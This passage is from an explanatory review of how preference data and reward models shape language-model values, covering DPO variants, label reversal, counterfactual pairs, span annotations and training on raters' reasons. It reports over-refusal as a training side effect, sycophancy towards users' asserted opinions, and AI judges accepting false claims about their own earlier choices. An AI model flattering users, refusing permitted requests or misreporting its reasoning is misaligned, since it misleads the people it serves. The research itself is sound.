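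Another experiment by Sun and colleagues shows that the gap between the two responses isn't enough to predict the result. They trained the SFT version of Olmo on the harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, in which the chosen responses were generally safer than the rejected ones, but the model became less safe. They attribute this to even the chosen responses being far less safe than what the model would have written by itself. The labels recorded only which response in each pair was better, so they didn't capture this difference.

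The effect of the preference labels also depended on the starting model. Reversing the labels in a subset of Olmo's DPO data shifted the model further than the original labels did, and towards refusal. Sun and colleagues infer that it was easier to reinforce the caution the model had learned during SFT than to undo it.

Developers may be able to predict some of these effects before training. In a shorter paper, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, the same researchers used Olmo's DPO data to predict the value changes, with a correlation of 0.74. They compared the model's internal states for the chosen and rejected responses, much as Liu and colleagues did for replies that support or oppose a value. Results across a wider range of models and datasets were less consistent, and Sun and colleagues call them somewhat inconclusive.

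### Can neutral conversations pass on cultural values?

Raters' choices about everyday subjects might carry traces of their culture, much as an AI judge's choices between number lists passed on a favourite animal in some tests. Two Stanford researchers looked for this in a small experiment they described on an online forum. They used DPO to train four copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, each on about 600 pairs from PRISM raters in a different country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). They used only conversations in which PRISM's organisers had not asked raters to talk about values or controversial topics.

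The researchers then compared how the models and people in each country answered international opinion surveys. No model matched its own country's opinions reliably better than it matched those of the other three.

The American and British models differed slightly in style. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. These were the only reliable differences among the 22 features checked, and checking that many would produce about one false positive by chance. A classifier correctly identified the model from its style 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

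The researchers call the work preliminary and warn that confounding factors or random noise could explain the patterns. They also say that finding no measurable effect on opinions doesn't show that neutral data never transmits them. A few hundred pairs may be too few to shift opinions that a model learned in pretraining. The style differences are also weak evidence of cultural differences, because the raters wrote their own prompts and people in different countries may have raised different subjects. Researchers could separate culture from subject matter by having raters in each country judge the same pairs, then training several copies of a model on each country's choices.

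## How can preference data be made to show what was approved?

Developers can make a preference label easier to interpret by pairing responses that differ in fewer ways, or by asking raters for more than which response they prefer. Both approaches have improved reward models and assistants in experiments, but some of the improvement comes from better responses in the data rather than from a clearer record of what raters approved.

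### Revising a response as little as possible

The debt pair is hard to interpret because A and B differ in many ways. A more informative pair would start from one response and change one thing. Suppose the model writes "Invest the money. Shares should earn you more than the card costs you." A reviser changes this to "Repay the card. It costs you more than shares should earn you." Neither version has bullet points, sums or sympathy, so a preference for the second can't reward any of those. In the two-feature calculation, the difference would be (1, 0), and all the credit would go to correctness.

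A second pair could compare A with the earlier response C, which adds only a question about the card's actual rate. Choosing C would be the first evidence in this example that a rater wants the question asked. The pair wouldn't completely isolate the effect of the question, because C is also slightly longer.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, built pairs like these automatically. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The revision always counted as the chosen response. The researchers then trained Llama on these pairs and on three other datasets with the same prompts. The table shows the largest gain, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers.

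| How the pairs were made | Tokens common to both responses | Gain with DPO | Gain with the best objective tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo revises Llama's answer | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo picks between two of Llama's answers | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| A judge picks between other models' answers | 18% | +1.10 | +2.70 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own new answer always beats Llama's | 24% | −5.00 | +2.45 |

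The last row is the most informative comparison. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses there too, but its new answers differed from Llama's in many more ways. DPO made the model worse, and training it only to imitate the chosen responses gave the best result in that row.

The advantage of revision is less certain than the first row suggests. Each figure comes from the best of 18 saved versions of the model, and the average gain for revised pairs was 2.93 points. On a later edition of the benchmark, training on revised pairs scored only 5.95, compared with 5.35 for Llama's own judged pairs. On AlpacaEval, training on the judged pairs scored higher.

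The revisions also changed more than one thing. In an example from the paper, GPT-4-turbo corrected a miscount of Parisian restaurants but also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. Nobody compared the two versions, so "chosen" means only that GPT-4-turbo wrote that version.

### Fixing the direction of the chosen response

DPO gained little from the revised pairs, perhaps because its loss doesn't determine whether the chosen response becomes likelier. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose two losses that do:

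APO-zero: L = −σ(r(chosen)) + σ(r(rejected))

APO-down: L = σ(r(chosen)) − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is DPO's implicit reward, which is positive when a response has become more likely than it was at the start. The next table applies all three losses to outcomes with the same gap of 1.5. Training minimizes the loss.

| Implicit reward of chosen and rejected | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
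| +1 and −0.5 | 0.20 | −0.35 | −0.09 |
| 0 and −1.5 | 0.20 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| −0.5 and −2 | 0.20 | −0.26 | −0.44 |

APO-zero tends to raise the probability of the chosen response, which suits data whose chosen responses are better than what the model already writes. APO-down tends to lower the probability of both responses, the rejected one more, which suits data whose chosen responses are worse than the model's own. In the pairs with responses from other models, about 80% of the chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and APO-down worked best on these pairs. On the revised pairs, it made the model worse.

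Choosing one of these losses sets a rough standard for whether the winner was good enough to imitate, which a pairwise label does not provide. But the developer sets one standard for the whole dataset, even though some winners may be excellent and others poor.

### Pairs in which the misleading feature loses

When a feature such as jargon often appears in good answers, developers can add pairs in which the bad answer has it. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five such features in reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, keeping the original chosen response as the preferred one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from LMArena.

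Disagreement with the majority of people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

The two-feature calculation shows how such a correction can overshoot. Its reward model gave 0.3 for correctness and 0.9 for each bullet point. If a new pair ranks a correct answer with no bullet points above a wrong one with three, the difference in features is (1, −3), and training on such pairs adds c × (1, −3) to the weights. At c = 0.3 the weights are 0.6 and 0, so bullet points no longer affect the reward. At c = 0.4 they are 0.7 and −0.3, so the reward model penalises bullet points even where they help the reader.

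Bharadwaj and colleagues also blame overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did. Developers therefore need to measure a bias before they correct it. The new pairs do not show that anyone dislikes lists or jargon, because no rater judged those pairs and the rejected response had already lost without the feature.

### Which labels count as errors?

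A pair can be clear and still record a choice that the developer rejects. Without collecting new judgments, Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels, starting with the pairs in which their refusal feature was strongest. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its accuracy on other subjects stayed within the margin of error.

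The visitors probably did prefer the response that complied, so it is odd to call the original labels errors. Reversing them is defensible because harmful answers can affect people other than the visitor who asked, but the new labels record the developer's policy instead of the visitor's approval. Reversing labels by the strength of a feature could also reverse some justified complaints about needless refusals.

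Movva and colleagues treated another disagreement, over lists versus paragraphs, as a matter of taste. They estimated a separate weight for each rater from up to 16 of that person's conversations, which improved predictions by up to 1.1%. Someone has to decide whether raters may differ about formatting but not about safety, because the data can't settle it.

Ordinary accuracy tests are also poor at revealing bad labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed a random 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. When half were reversed, the labels contained no information about quality, yet the reward model's scores followed response length more closely than before.

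### Marking passages and rating qualities separately

Raters can also show which parts of a response they approve of. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had four people read pairs of long responses and highlight the passages they liked or disliked. The raters also ticked reasons from a list of 39 and picked the better response. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had written the responses, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each new version counted as preferred to the one before it.

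The researchers trained the same model on different pairs made from this data. People then compared the trained models' answers, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 |
| Plain choices between two responses | 277 | 1465 |
| Original response and first edit | 277 | 1525 |
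| Original response and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Each edit and the next, sampled | 277 | 1620 |
| Each edit and the next, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between the last row and plain choices means the better model should win about 73% of the time. The uncertainty range is 4 to 247 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. Annotation time rose only 9%, from 419 to 455 seconds per pair, mainly because reading two long responses already takes most of the time.

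This experiment doesn't isolate the value of the marks. The plain choices were between two responses that Llama wrote, while the other datasets contained improved responses. A fairer control would have Llama revise its responses without marks from raters, which CH-Wang and colleagues say they have not tried.

Marking passages also leaves much unclear about what raters approved. Raters agreed moderately on which response was better but hardly at all on which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues reply that raters were not asked to mark everything, and might have endorsed each other's marks. That is reasonable, but it means that leaving a passage unmarked doesn't mean the rater approved it. In the debt example, a rater could highlight the sum in A and comment that it depends on an unchecked rate. This would record the omission, but it wouldn't show why the bullet points were left unmarked.

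Raters can also judge each quality separately. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a reward model for scientific hypotheses that gives one score for each quality scientists rated. The model's loss is the sum over qualities d of α_d × L_d, where L_d is the Bradley-Terry loss for that quality and α_d is its weight. If raters judged the debt answers this way, better formatting would raise only an answer's format score.

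Ordinary reinforcement learning still needs a single reward number, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give format relative to advice. Raters who score qualities separately may also still let one quality affect their judgment of another. The crowdworkers who checked for factual errors missed more of them when the wording was assertive. Developers may also discard the separate scores. For one dataset in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), raters scored five qualities, including correctness and verbosity, but the researchers built the pairs from helpfulness alone.

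### Training on reasons

The simplest way to use a recorded reason is to make the model predict it. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people watch two clips of an agent's behaviour, pick one and tag their reasons, and the reward model learns to predict both the pick and the tags. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) adds a similar term to the DPO loss, training the policy to produce the written reason given the prompt and the preference. In both cases the reason influences the network's weights, but neither method requires the model's preference to depend on the reason, so a model could learn to write "sound advice" while still favouring responses with bullet points.

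Generative reward models write a critique before giving a verdict, which connects the verdict more closely to the reasons for it. But *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these models often reach the right verdict with a poor critique. In one example about the French Revolution, a model called both answers factually correct and picked one for its better structure. The human critic had picked the same answer because the other contained historical errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined a correct verdict with a flawed critique 26% of the time, and one smaller model did so 44% of the time. These figures may be too high, because the researchers judged each critique by its similarity to a human one, and a sound critique can make different points.

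The researchers trained models on the written justifications that NVIDIA had collected but left out of its own reward modelling. A correct verdict earned one point, plus a bonus if the critique's main arguments sufficiently matched those in the human's critique. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, became more accurate with the bonus than when only verdicts were rewarded. Good human critiques are expensive, so the researchers also trained a second model to predict the bonus for pairs that lacked one.

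*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns such critiques into rubrics, which list the points that a good critique of a particular pair should cover. A critique that covers m points correctly, omits u and misstates e scores 2m / (2m + u + 2e). Suppose the rubric for the debt pair lists the advice, the sum, the user's shame and the unchecked rate. A critique that gets the first two right, misstates the third and omits the fourth scores 4/7, or 0.57. A critique earns this score as a bonus only if its verdict is correct.

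The method used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with plain labels. It outperformed both training on verdicts alone and the similarity bonus on seven benchmarks, with both base models. This is the most direct evidence that adding a limited number of reasons can improve on choices alone. But for the 48,000 pairs with plain labels, the only training signal for the rubrics is whether they rank critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. A rubric whose only criterion is bullet points could pass that test on the debt pair, so the method may extend reasons too far, as well as choices.

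Rubrics made without human reasons have the same weakness. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) call a rubric helpful if it moves a reward model towards the recorded choice and misleading if it moves the model away. Training on this contrast improved accuracy on one benchmark by up to 6.5 points over reward models trained on the same choices. The researchers also found that poor rubrics did active harm. But "uses bullet points" would count as a helpful rubric if it moved the model towards a recorded choice of A.

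A language model can also guess the reasons for a choice. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, had GPT-4o infer which features led to each choice. For every pair, it had to pick one of five options under each of five headings, such as style and tone, so it had to name some aspect of tone even if tone had played no part. The researchers then kept the mix of features constant over several rounds of training, which raised the AlpacaEval win rate 2.11 points more than a standard method did.

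### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Raters may not know why they chose a response. In another experiment, Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps.

One participant had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised this answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

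This result shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice, but not that 91% of choices are arbitrary. The participants could no longer see both responses, the texts were unfamiliar, and some of their explanations still matched the response they had originally picked. Wu also cites an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned its position.

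AI judges are not a clear improvement. Most of the 15 models Wu tested objected when falsely told that they had chosen the other response. When their earlier reasoning was missing from the conversation, some objected far less often. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%.

A stated reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the choice. A rater who was drawn to response A by its warmth but cites its advice has at least endorsed good advice as a reason for choosing. Developers may care more about that endorsement than about the original impulse. The Lucifer case shows the danger of relying on such endorsements, because the participant endorsed a false statement.

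Wu recommends asking raters to commit to explicit criteria before they choose. Researchers could also test a rater's stated reason with a minimal revision. If a rater says the advice decided the choice, researchers could show response A to the same rater with only the advice reversed. Repeating some pairs, as proposed earlier for detecting weak preferences, would reveal unstable choices but not mistaken explanations.

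### Separating parts of the reward

Instead of changing the labels, developers can change what the reward model takes from them. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to favour whatever in a response relates to its prompt. They train a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. The reconstruction error s is low when the response closely reflects the prompt. They add the errors to the usual loss:

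L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k × (s(chosen) − s(rejected)))

The constant k sets the strength of the correction. If the chosen response has the lower error, the added term is negative, so the reward model has to score that response further above the rejected one to reach the same loss. In effect, the final score is the ordinary score minus k × s.

A model with 9 billion parameters improved from 83.22% to 86.83% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models. On pairs of longer and shorter versions of the same answer, accuracy rose from 24.6% to 48.0%, close to the 50% expected of a model unaffected by length. The method doesn't require a list of misleading features, and its decoder took less than an hour to train on one graphics card.

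The method does assume that raters approved what relates to the prompt. But honesty is welcome in reply to any prompt, and advice to invest is as relevant to the debt question as advice to repay. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reward factual errors that stay on topic. Because it also treats refusals of harmful requests as off-topic, they switched the correction off for about 7% of pairs, and accuracy on safety still fell slightly.

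Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the reward for a single problem, sycophancy, into parts. They wrote questions with two opposing sets of evidence and had the user assert an opinion with three levels of claimed authority. The reward has five terms:

- Pressure resistance rewards staying close to the answer the model gave without pressure.
- Context fidelity rewards following the evidence in the prompt.
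- Position consistency rewards taking the side that the evidence supports when it contradicts the user.
- Agreement suppression penalises hedging and endorsing the user's opinion.
- Factual correctness applies only to mathematics and physics.

Another model computes these terms by checking whether one text implies or contradicts another, so the method replaces preference labels rather than interpreting them. Removing the position term made answers change much less with the evidence but barely affected their resistance to pressure, which suggests that the terms influence different behaviors.

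On a separate test in which the user suggests a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by about 16 points in all five models, from 71.5% to 55.0% for Llama 3.1. Most of the reward uses the model's own answer without pressure as its standard. If that answer to the debt question recommended investing, training would reward the model for defending it.

### Does someone have to name the irrelevant feature first?

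One objection to these remedies is that they work only for features someone has already thought of, while two responses can differ in countless ways. This applies well to the counterfactual pairs, since developers have to specify jargon before GPT-4o can add it. It applies only partly to Mohsin and colleagues' results. Their training also reduced excessive validation of users, which it had not targeted directly, but it didn't reduce sycophancy in cases where avoiding it requires challenging the premise of a question or a user's moral view.

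Other methods need less foresight. Movva and colleagues derive their features from the data, so the developer can discover a bias and then decide what to do about it. Lu and colleagues replace the list of bad features with a general rule, though the rule fails on refusals. Someone still has to judge what is relevant, but can do so after looking at the data or by stating a general principle.

Naming what matters is also easier than listing everything that doesn't. If a rater writes that A should have checked the interest rate, and a reviser adds that question and changes nothing else, the bullet points, the warmth and the offer of a budget appear in both versions, so nobody has to identify them as irrelevant. CH-Wang and colleagues' procedure comes closest to this, because the raters' complaints determine what changes. It depends on the reviser making no other changes and on a loss that works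 on two nearly identical responses. When CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on their stepwise edits, training sometimes broke down completely.
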